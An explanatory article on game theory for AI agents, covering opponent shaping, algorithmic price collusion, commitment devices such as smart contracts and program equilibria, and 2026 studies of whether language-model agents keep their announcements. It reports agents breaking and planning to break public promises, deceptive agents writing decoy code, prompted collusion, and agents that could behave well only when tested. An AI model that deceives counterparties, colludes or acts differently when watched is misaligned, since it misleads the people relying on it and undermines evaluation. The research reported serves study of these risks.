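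This time the rival doesn't need to see the instruction, because its agent learns to sell less by responding to what the first firm's agent does. Repetition replaces disclosure, which weakens Katz's objection but doesn't remove it. Kolumbus and Nisan assume that each user reports once and then leaves the agents alone. A user who could change the report later might wait until the rival's agent had learned to sell 3, then tell its own agent the truth and earn up to 20.25 a round until the rival's agent adjusted.

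Lying to the agent can also replace commitment in the two-by-two game. Given the true payoffs, the leader's agent learns to play U, and its owner gets 2. The owner could instead tell the agent that playing D against L is worth 5, not its true value of 1. Under the reported payoffs, D is better against L and U is better against R. Over time, the two agents average U half the time and L a quarter of the time, which gives the owner a true payoff of 3. If the owner claims 101 instead of 5, L falls to 1% and the owner averages 3.48, almost the full value of committing to the best lottery. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that a player with one action that is always best can gain from some lie of this kind whenever the Stackelberg outcome differs from the Nash equilibrium.

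Platforms that supply agents to their users can't assume honest inputs, even in settings where honesty was optimal without agents. Kolumbus and Nisan report that in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and truthful bidding is normally optimal, users of learning agents gain by misreporting how much they value the item. In a first-price auction, where people normally bid less than their true value, users do best to tell their agents the truth.

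### Agents that shape how others learn

Developers often train an agent as though everyone around it were part of a fixed environment. Garrido-Merchán notes that this is correct only if the other agents aren't learning too. In opponent shaping, an agent tries to exploit the others' learning by choosing its behaviour partly for its effect on what they will learn.

The idea took its current form in Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, whose method is known as LOLA. Write $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ for their expected payoffs. A naive learner adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its payoff, treating the other's policy as fixed. A LOLA agent predicts the other's next adjustment and aims to maximise

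$$V_1(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the other agent's learning step. In the quantity duopoly, a naive learner changes its sales in proportion to $12 - 2q_1 - q_2$, which is how much profit it gains from another unit. The LOLA update adds $\eta q_1$, to allow for the sales the rival will give up in response. When $\eta$ is one half, the naive rival moves straight to its best response at each step, and the LOLA agent settles at 6 while the rival settles at 3. The shaper has become the Stackelberg leader. Two LOLA agents settle at 4.8 each and earn 11.5, the same poor result as two owners who both reward revenue.

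Foerster and colleagues got a much better result in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Naive learners ended up defecting, but pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat, cooperating as long as the other did. The result differs from the duopoly's because a policy there is only an amount to sell. In the repeated game, a policy specifies how to react to the last round, so an agent can teach its opponent that cooperating is in its own interest.

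A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is a naive learner. This is false when both use LOLA, and they are then like two firms that each believe they are leading. *COLA* (2022) set out to correct this assumption. LOLA also looks only one step ahead and, in its basic form, needs access to the other agent's parameters, although Foerster and colleagues tested a version that estimates them from behaviour.

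Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested shaping by training two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, as they played simple games against each other. One copy updated its parameters after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after every five episodes, and its prompt contained a running count of all past outcomes, so it could learn how its choices changed the other's behaviour over time. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting, but a shaper could steer its opponent into exploitable positions. In games where both could gain from coordination, such as a version of the prisoner's dilemma altered to favour cooperation, shaping improved the joint result.

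In the experiment, both players' parameters were changing as they played. A model whose parameters are fixed once it is in use can't be shaped in this way, though it may still adapt to what is in its context. The experiment is more relevant to agents whose owners regularly retrain them on records of past dealings, because a counterparty can then influence what they learn.

### Pricing software in real markets

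Online retailers already delegate pricing to software, and they react at different speeds. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected 3.6 million hourly prices for allergy drugs at five large US retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two of the retailers could change a price within the hour, one changed prices once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday morning.

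The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones' price changes. When one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the fastest retailer made 13% more price changes than usual to the same product over the next three days, and the second fastest made 34% more. The slow retailers also charged more for identical products. The daily retailer's prices were about 10% higher than the fastest retailer's, and the weekly retailers' prices were 28% and 33% higher.

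This is the pattern of the price duopoly in the first section, where the follower undercuts the leader but both charge more than in simultaneous play. A retailer that can reprice only on Sundays has little to gain from a low price, because it is stuck with that price for the week and knows that its rivals' software will respond. Brown and MacKay fitted a model of the market to their data and estimated that the differences in technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with a market in which all five retailers set prices simultaneously. The 5% comes from a simulation and depends on their model of demand. Retailers' prices may also differ for reasons unrelated to speed, such as convenience, but that wouldn't explain why the fast retailers react to the slow ones.

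Software that sets a price by following a rival's needs the rival to lead. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon booksellers that each followed the other. One set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each full round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the book eventually cost nearly $24 million.

Competition authorities worry mostly about collusion, which economists usually define by threats, with each firm keeping its price high because the other would punish a cut. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) showed that prices can approach the monopoly level without such threats. In the paper's basic model, two sellers repeatedly offer the same product to a buyer who will pay up to 1, and the seller with the lower price makes the sale. Ordinary competition drives the price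 close to zero. But if the first seller deploys a no-regret learning algorithm, and the second chooses any pricing policy that earns it at least as much as pricing at random, the average price stays above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price and both sellers share the proceeds. The proven fraction is small, but the paper's numerical evidence indicates that the true fraction is at least $2/e$, or about 74%.

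A simple random pricing rule shows where that figure comes from. The second seller charges between 0.37 and 1. Its price exceeds any given $x$ between those limits with probability $0.37/x$, and equals 1 with probability 0.37. The learner makes a sale at price $x$ with probability $0.37/x$, so it earns 0.37 on average whichever price it picks in that range. The second seller can make a price just below 1 the learner's best choice by changing these probabilities very slightly. The learner then sells only when the second seller charges 1, and earns about 0.37. The second seller makes all the other sales and also earns about 0.37, so the buyer pays 0.74 on average.

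The second seller's rule ignores what the first one charges, so it can't contain a threat, and the first seller's algorithm is designed only to minimize regret over its prices. A ban on software that punishes rivals would cover neither. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that the first seller can even use an algorithm with no swap regret, and neither seller would gain by switching to another algorithm. Earlier work had shown that prices would become competitive if both sellers used such algorithms, so a regulator would have to check all the software in a market together. The model assumes that buyers purchase the same amount at any price up to 1 and that each seller sees the other's pricing probabilities. Sellers in real markets have less information and fewer rounds to learn from.

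Language models complicate this further because their goal is text that they have to interpret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point to experiments from 2024 in which language models fixed prices or divided up markets. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro compete on quantity and bid for shares of a resource. Agents prompted to maximise their own payoff for the current round only converged on the Nash equilibrium, while agents prompted to maximise their total over many rounds changed their actions slowly and cautiously.

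A third prompt produced cooperation. In the bidding game, two agents that each valued the whole resource at 2 would each bid 0.5 and earn 0.5 in the Nash equilibrium. With the new prompt, they lowered their bids together; if both bid 0.1, each would earn 0.9. Yao and colleagues present this as a tendency to cooperate when agents get the chance. But they had told the agents in the prompt that lower bids would benefit everyone, recommended a low bid as a signal, and instructed them to punish a rival that took advantage. The result shows that the agents could carry out a collusive strategy, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have found one unprompted. When there were more than two agents and each saw only the total of the others' actions, they did not come close to the best joint outcome even with this prompt.

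A firm's prompt to its AI agent has the same role as the manager's contract in Fershtman and Judd's model. The same underlying agent will compete or collude depending on a few lines of text, which the firm can change at any time and which rivals and regulators don't normally see.

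## How an AI agent could be bound to a policy

Other parties have little reason to rely on an AI agent's announced policy if the agent's owner can change it at will. In the two-by-two game, an agent that has announced D gains 1 by switching to U once the follower has settled on R, so the announcement is credible only if something prevents the switch or penalizes it by more than 1.

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys methods that advanced AI systems might use to bind themselves to a policy, including transparent designs, outside verifiers, automatic mechanisms, specially built delegates and reputation. Leskelä finds potentially serious drawbacks in all of them. The table compares five devices that an agent's owner could use.

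| Device | What it binds | Who can check it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | The future earnings of a name | Anyone who sees past dealings | The owner changes the agent behind the name, or drops the name |
| Legal contract | The owner | A court | Enforcement costs more than the deal is worth |
| Deposit in a smart contract | The money deposited | Anyone who can read the contract | The temptation exceeds the deposit, or a side deal cancels the penalty |
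| Secure hardware | The program on one machine | Anyone who trusts the chip | The owner switches the machine off or sends another agent |
| Published code or weights | Nothing by itself | Anyone who can understand them | The owner runs something else, or nobody can predict the behaviour |

### Reputation, contracts and deposits

Reputation can make a pledge credible, though it doesn't strictly bind anyone. Suppose the agent plays the two-by-two game repeatedly, and followers play R until the agent breaks its word, then L in every later game. By breaking its word, the agent gains an extra 1 today but loses 1 in every later game, so it keeps its word if the chance of another game is always at least 50%. If today's stakes are ten times larger than usual, that chance has to be at least 91%. Leskelä warns that honesty on small deals is therefore weak evidence of honesty on large ones, especially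 if winning a large one could eliminate the other party.

When an owner retrains or replaces an agent, its past record becomes a poor guide to future behaviour, and an owner with a bad record can start again under a new name. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose tying each agent to a verified person or company, as a licence plate ties a car to its driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only for legal action.

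This link would also make contracts easier to enforce. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a contract binds the person or company behind it, who still owes what the agent promised even after replacing it. However, Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall* that contracts leave gaps and are costly to enforce, which matters a lot if agents make thousands of small deals a day. Chan and colleagues also note that an agent that misunderstands its user may commit money to something the user doesn't want.

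A smart contract can hold a deposit and pay it out automatically, without the courts. It is a program on a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The other party can read the contract before relying on it. In the two-by-two game, the agent would need to deposit slightly more than 1. The contract also needs a reliable digital report of what the agent did. Such a report is easy to get when the agent has to make a payment, but hard to get when the contract depends on the condition of a building.

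Side deals are another weakness. Suppose the contract destroys a deposit of 1.5 if the follower reports that the agent played U. The agent could play U and pay the follower 0.1 to stay silent, and the follower would accept because it gets nothing for reporting. If the contract instead pays the deposit to the follower, the agent must pay at least 1.5 for silence and no longer gains by switching to U. Even this fails if the follower is a second account with the same owner as the agent.

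*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how commitments on blockchains fail when real money is involved. A fixed penalty doesn't deter an agent from breaking a commitment when the gain is unusually large, and this kind of mismatch has led to losses of $20 million. The operators who decide the order of transactions can see a commitment before it takes effect and trade just ahead of it. If the parties rely on an intermediary to report the facts, one party can bribe it.

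### Proving which program is running

Secure hardware can show that an agent is running a program that would keep its commitment, whereas a deposit penalizes the agent for breaking it. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip issues a signed statement of which program is inside, and others can check the signature remotely. Schlegel and Sun report that running a language model in this environment on Nvidia's Hopper chips slows it by no more than about 7%.

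Researchers have extracted secrets from such sealed chips by measuring timing and memory use. A mathematical proof of which program ran would remove the need to trust the chip, but in 2023 Sun and colleagues estimated that such a proof takes 10 to 20 times the normal running time, even for models as small as GPT-2.

The owner can also still shut the agent down. Chan and colleagues make this point about commitments that change an agent's weights so that it will take some action. The owner could also leave the sealed agent running and use a different one to make the deal. Secure hardware is therefore most useful when only the sealed program holds something the deal requires, such as the key to an account.

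### Reading a program or a model's weights

Knowing which program is running helps only if the other party can tell what that program will do. Most AI agents run on neural networks, and Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that other agents cannot make sense of a network's weights. Leskelä makes a similar point with the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers have mapped its 302 neurons but cannot explain most of what they do. The comparison is imperfect, because the map doesn't show how strongly the neurons affect one another, while anyone with a model's weights can run the model. But seeing how a model behaves in some situations doesn't establish what it will do in others.

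Agents that can't inspect each other could rely on a third party. Leskelä considers a jointly built system, with far more computing power than the agents, that would judge whether an agent intends to keep its commitments. The system would have to use fewer resources than the agents gained from the deals it made possible. A network of partial trust would take fewer resources. If agent A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because of past dealings, B can vouch for A and C to each other.

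Lin and colleagues suggest writing the policy as ordinary source code and having a language model interpret it for the other side. The policy binds the agent only if the code itself takes the actions. The owner may not have to publish the code. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* describes cryptographic tools that let a party irrevocably "commit to some secret information" and later prove statements about it.

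### Cooperating with an identical program

If two agents can read each other's programs, each can make its action depend on the other's program. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces such conditional commitments to Schelling's 1956 essay and to a 1971 book by Nigel Howard, in which only one player at a time could make its choice conditional. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz let all the players do so by having each submit a program that receives the others' source code and then acts for its player.

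Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator earns 0. Without programs, both would defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe a program that changes this:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

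If both players submit the program, each earns 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who deviated earns at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect if the other program differs by even one character. If a second programmer writes the same rule but adds a space, both programs defect and each player earns 1. Players who want to cooperate must therefore agree on the precise text beforehand.

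The text must also be what the other player actually runs. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) consider players who can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes a different action. They proved that if both players can do this, the only outcomes that programs can sustain without randomising are the Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing an agent as a black box has the same problem if the agent can tell a test from a real deal, because it can then behave well in every test and defect in real deals.

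### Proofs about the other program

Checking what the other program does, instead of how its author wrote it, can make cooperation less fragile. Duclaux and colleagues analyse a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

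No program can exploit DupocBot if DupocBot's proof system proves only true statements. An opponent earns 3 if it provably cooperates and 1 if it defects. Two DupocBots therefore form an equilibrium if they cooperate with each other, but it isn't obvious that they do, since each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act.

A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this. Write $P$ for the statement that both programs cooperate, and $\Box P$ for the statement that $P$ has a proof. If $P$ had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so $P$ would be true. The programs can prove this much, which is the statement $\Box P \to P$. Löb's theorem says that

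$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P,$$

so a system that can prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$. Both programs find that proof and cooperate. With a limit on the length of proofs, the argument still works if the limit is high enough. Extra spaces and renamed variables do no harm.

The default matters, though. CupodBot has the opposite default and cooperates unless it can prove that the other program defects. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open problem by proving that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, so DupocBot's player earns 5 and CupodBot's earns 0. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and the proof system treats the two words alike, so the programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

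Proofs about behavior work for short, tidy programs, but Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do.

### Simulating the other program

A program can instead simulate the other program and copy what it does. If both do this, however, each simulates the other simulating it, and the process never ends. To avoid this, Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that a program cooperate outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy it.

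When two such programs meet, each simulation has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being the last. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the chain contains ten runs on average, and only about 1% of chains contain more than 44. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move it simulated, so both players cooperate and earn 3.

A program that always defects earns 5 in the 10% of cases where its opponent cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.4. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either, as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most one third. The method treats programs the same if they behave the same, and it only requires being able to run the other program, so it also works for neural networks.

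This approach doesn't extend easily to more than two players. With three players, each program has to simulate two others. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each simulation then starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the tenth generation has more than 350 simulations on average. Simulating just one opponent, chosen at random, keeps the number down, but if program 2 defects in program 1's simulation, program 1 can't determine whether program 2 defected first or was punishing program 3.

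Cooper and colleagues solve this with a shared list of random numbers that determines how deep the simulations go. Every program reads the same list and passes a shortened version to the programs it simulates, so all the chains of simulations end together. This requires someone to supply the list and the players to trust it.

### What else programs can sustain

Tennenholtz's construction works for far more than mutual cooperation. His general result, a folk theorem, covers any set of payoffs that satisfies two conditions. The players must be able to produce the payoffs with some combination of independent strategies, and each player $i$ must receive at least

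$$\min_{s_{-i}} \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, s_{-i}),$$

which is the most it can secure when the others choose their strategies $s_{-i}$ to hold it down. Payoffs that meet both conditions are exactly the ones that program equilibria can achieve. Cooper and colleagues showed that simulation achieves nearly all of them with shared random numbers, but not without.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by defecting, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as do some very unequal arrangements. For example, both players could submit the same program, under which player 2 always cooperates, player 1 cooperates slightly more than a third of the time, and each defects if the other submits anything different. Player 1 then earns about 4.3 and player 2 barely more than 1, but player 2 can't do better by submitting a different program.

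Other games have equilibria that are worse for everybody than ordinary play. In the quantity duopoly, both firms could use a program that sells 5.9 units if the other firm's program is identical and 12 if it isn't. The price would then be 0.2 and each firm would earn 1.18, compared with 16 if neither used a program. Neither firm would gain by withdrawing its program, because the other's would then sell 12 units and leave it with no profit. Readable programs therefore make good agreements possible but don't make them likely, and each party has reason to be the first to publish a program that favours itself.

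### When one side can simulate the other

Often only one side's program is available to inspect. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000 savings. An honest AI would make $50,000, which she and the company would split, while a dishonest one would take all $150,000. If she can't inspect the AI, she keeps her money in the bank and neither side gains anything.

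Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. In one equilibrium, the company makes its AI dishonest 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. Some dishonesty has to remain, because Alice would not pay to check an AI that was certain to be honest. If simulation cost only $1,000, she would simulate just as often, but the AI would be dishonest only 1% of the time. Walking away is still an equilibrium at either price.

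If simulation is cheap enough that it is sure to happen, the simulated player becomes the Stackelberg leader, which can hurt the simulator. Kovařík and colleagues give this example, with the simulator's payoff first:

| | Simulated player plays Left | Simulated player plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator plays Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator plays Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is better for the simulated player in both rows, so it chooses Left, and the simulator responds with Down and earns 2. If the simulator is certain to simulate, the simulated player can choose Right. The simulator's best response is then Up, which earns it only 1, so it would be better off if it were unable to simulate.

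Threats can work the same way. Suppose an agent's program will destroy data worth 10 to a firm unless the firm pays 5, although destroying the data would cost the agent 1. If the firm can't see the program, it may well assume the agent is bluffing, but if it simulates the program, it learns that the threat is real and pays.

Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes its best response to what it sees. But a firm known to refuse such demands whatever it sees would give nobody a reason to write the program. It could also decline to look at the program. Leskelä argues that this option makes threats harder to commit to than cooperation, because verifying a complicated commitment takes effort from both sides, and the target of a threat has little reason to help. Courts don't help make threats binding either, because they wouldn't enforce a contract that requires a kidnapper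 to kill a hostage.

Simple automatic mechanisms are an exception, because a target can understand them without much help. Leskelä gives the example of a Soviet system thought to have been able to launch nuclear retaliation based on sensor readings alone. Such mechanisms are better suited to destruction than to trade, because the terms of a trade are usually too complicated for them. They can also go off by mistake.

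### Sharing a secret on condition

Agents often need information about each other that isn't in their program text, such as what a product is worth. An agent can lose out by revealing this information. Suppose a researcher's agent offers a firm a report of a flaw in its software. Half of such reports are real and worth 10 to the firm, and the rest are worthless. Without reading the report, the firm will pay at most 5, but the owner of a real one can get 6 elsewhere. If the firm reads the report first, it no longer needs to pay for it.

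Schlegel and Sun propose that the buyer use an agent that can commit to forgetting. The firm's agent reads the report inside secure hardware. If the report is real, the agent pays 8, which leaves both sides better off by 2. Otherwise, the hardware erases everything the agent read. The seller discloses the secret because the buyer must either pay for it or lose it, a condition that a human buyer could not credibly promise to meet.

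The same idea could help in bargaining. Two sealed agents could compare the most a buyer will pay with the least a seller will accept, settle on a price in between, and erase both figures if no deal is possible. An agent that forgets past offers also can't hold out for the sake of a reputation for toughness.

But secure hardware can't guarantee that an owner gave its agent the right figures, and Kolumbus and Nisan's results suggest that owners would often gain by misstating them. Conditional disclosure is therefore more reliable for information the agent can check itself, such as whether a flaw is real. It also requires that the agent pass on none of the information before the erasure, through a hidden copy or the wording of its messages.

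### Language models that write and read programs

Early attempts to play games with programs that could read each other's source code went badly. In a 2013 tournament of this kind, the top three programs did not use their opponents' code and played randomly, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass 2026). Language models can now read such code, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner 2025) tested how well they do it, using 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict from the code whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

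OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct. Replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string lowered its score only to 84%, so it was not just relying on descriptive names. Reasoning step by step improved accuracy greatly. Mistral Small, for instance, scored 40% when it answered at once and 80% when it reasoned first. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

An 88% success rate could be enough for conditional cooperators to outscore a defector in a simple case. If two conditional cooperators each misread the other 12% of the time, independently, they average 2.87 in the one-round prisoner's dilemma above. A program that always defects averages 1.48 against them if they misread it equally often. But nobody had written the 239 programs to deceive a language model, and an opponent that found code the model always misjudged would score 5.

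In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players collect coins on a grid. In the coin game, a player gains 1 point for taking a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of that colour. Each pairing of agents played ten matches of ten stages. At each stage, each agent wrote a program to play the game for it, and each program could read the other's code. From the second stage on, the agents could study their opponent's previous program before writing a new one.

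Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation (the cooperative agents), and some to deceive where it helped. All three types generally earned most against the cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate amount to the others. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use decoy code with any frequency, but they did not earn much more than their opponents.

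The researchers then simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the coin game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

This is limited evidence for program equilibrium. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which sustains cooperation through repetition without reading any code. The agents could also replace their programs after every stage, so each commitment lasted only ten rounds.

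### Strategies written in plain language

Glass uses short texts instead of code as strategies. In the August 2026 experiment, a language model reads both players' texts and decides what the first player's text implies. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. The recipient has no say. Each of nine strategies acted as dictator towards all nine, including a copy of itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

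Glass measures the value of receiving $v$ units as $\ln(1 + v)$, so each extra unit is worth less than the last. Taking everything is worth 4.11 to the dictator, and sharing is worth 3.43 to each player. A dictator who shares gives up 0.68 and the other player gains 3.43, so receiving a share once makes up for sharing about five times. The table shows the top three strategies and the two unconditional ones, which came last.

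| Strategy | Rule as dictator | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with this strategy | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, except those that also share with takers | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat the recipient as it would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.43 |

Selfish did badly because only Generous shared with it. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with it on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 on 78. The texts left open what happens when Mirror meets Mirror, since sharing and taking are equally consistent with the rule, and the judge chose sharing. Cooperation between two such strategies thus depended on the judge's inclination, whereas DupocBot would have needed a proof.

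The ranking depends on how Glass values money. If 60 units were worth exactly twice as much as 30, sharing would create no extra value, and in Glass's analysis Selfish would have the same share of the population as each of the top three. Seven of the nine strategies were also conditional, which left few strategies that Selfish could exploit. Because the judge applied each text as written, no owner could publish one strategy and follow another.

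Policies can clash even when they are binding, readable and well-meant. The strategy Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, because Generous rewards takers, while Chivalry takes from any strategy that would take from Generous. Both Cooperation coalition and Chivalry share with cooperators and punish Selfish, but they take from each other.

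## Whether language-model agents keep their promises

An agent with no readable program and no deposit at stake can still announce in ordinary language what it will do, but nothing then stops it from doing something else. In 2026, several experiments tested how often language models keep their word in this situation and which arrangements get them to cooperate.

### Breaking an announcement in a single round

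Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six games for three to five players:

- **Diner's Dilemma:** The players split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders a cheap dish or an expensive one.
- **Public Goods:** Each player puts up to 5 tokens into a pool, which grows by half and then goes back to the players in equal shares.
- **Volunteer's Dilemma:** A volunteer gets 0. The others get 1 if anybody volunteers, but everyone loses 5 if nobody does.
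- **Tragedy of the Commons:** Each player catches up to 5 fish, but they all get nothing if the total exceeds 3 per player.
- **El Farol Bar:** Going to the bar pays off only if fewer than half of the players go.
- **Weakest Link:** Effort is costly, and the reward depends on whoever makes the least effort.

The researchers told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then asked what it would actually do. They covered every combination of announcements, asked each question five times and took the most common answer. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

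Shi and colleagues sort these departures by who gains. The examples in this table are for three players.

| Kind | Effect on the model | Effect on the group | Example | How often models took the opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | Announces 2 fish when the others plan to catch 5 in total, then catches 4 | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | Announces 5 tokens for the pool, then puts in none | 38.4% |
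| Altruistic | Doesn't gain | Better off | Announces the expensive dish, then orders the cheap one | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't gain | No better off | Announces 2 fish when the others plan to catch 5, then catches 5, so the lake collapses | 19.3% |

Each rate covers only the scenarios that offered an opportunity of that kind, so the four don't add up to 100%.

The labels also assume that everybody else keeps their word. If three players all announce that they will volunteer, a player who backs out alone gains 1 because the other two still volunteer, and this counts as win-win. If all three back out, each loses 5. Shi and colleagues point out that some broken promises that count as sabotage may be failed gambles of this sort, made by players who hoped that somebody else would step in.

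The 56.6% figure is a poor measure of dishonesty because the prompts told the models to maximise their payout and set no penalty for breaking an announcement. In Public Goods, a player that ignored its own announcement and made its best response to everyone else's would contribute nothing, since it gets back at most half of each token it contributes. It would therefore break five of the six possible announcements, or 83%, as GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B did. In the Diner's Dilemma, the same player would always order the expensive dish and break half of its announcements. Across all six games, it would break between 63% and 67%, depending on how it handled ties in the fishing game. GPT-5-mini broke 66.7%. On average, the models kept to their announcements slightly more often than a pure payoff-maximiser would.

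A low rate of broken announcements is not clear evidence of honesty either. Qwen3-30B never broke an announcement in the three-player version of Public Goods, but in Weakest Link it passed up more than 90% of its chances to make itself better off without hurting anyone. It may have repeated its announcement without working out the payoffs.

Shi and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to rate how far the explanation for each of 20,428 departures acknowledged the broken promise. Most of the models usually either didn't mention the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the change. The researchers see this as unreflective optimisation rather than deliberate deception. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and the researchers had written the announcement, so the model may not have treated it as its own promise.

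### Planning to break an announcement

A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the models write their own announcements. Five agents played one of the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, read any earlier announcements, made its own public announcement, and then chose an action. The agents then saw each other's actions and rated how much they trusted each other.

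This table shows how often agents did something other than what they had announced when all five were copies of the same model. The figure in brackets is the share of those cases in which the agent had planned to announce one thing and do another.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
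| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public Goods | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

How often each model keeps its word depends on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement it made in Weakest Link but broke most of those it made in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Of the three models, Llama broke the fewest announcements in the fishing game and the most in the other five games.

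Overall, the agents had planned about 79% of their breaches. This is consistent with the earlier finding that models rarely mention breaking a promise, because here the researchers asked for a plan. They asked separately in the prompt what the agent would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The agent also saw its plan again before acting, so the plan probably influenced the action. Shi and colleagues warn that the written plan may not reflect the computation that produced the behaviour.

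Agents can break their announcements and still cooperate. In the Diner's Dilemma, each player earns 3 if all five order the cheap dish and 2 if all five order the expensive one. GPT agents kept announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and earned 2. Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99. The false announcements did not deceive either group for long, since agents in both rated their trust in each other at just above 1 out of 5.

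In the Volunteer's Dilemma, breaking an announcement can look harmless but do damage when every agent does it. In the first round, 98% of Llama agents and 60% of Claude agents broke their announcements. No agent in any of those groups volunteered, so they all lost 5.

### Honesty over ten rounds

Some groups became much more honest with experience. In the Diner's Dilemma, all the Claude agents broke their announcements in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and the rate stayed below 30% after that. In Public Goods, the rate fell from 97% to 5% among GPT agents and from 100% to 8% among Claude agents.

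This honesty didn't always make the agents more cooperative. Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma earned about 2 in every round because they had learned to announce the expensive dish, not to order the cheap one. In Public Goods, GPT agents became honest about contributing almost nothing, but Claude agents' average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, out of a possible 7.50 if everyone contributed everything.

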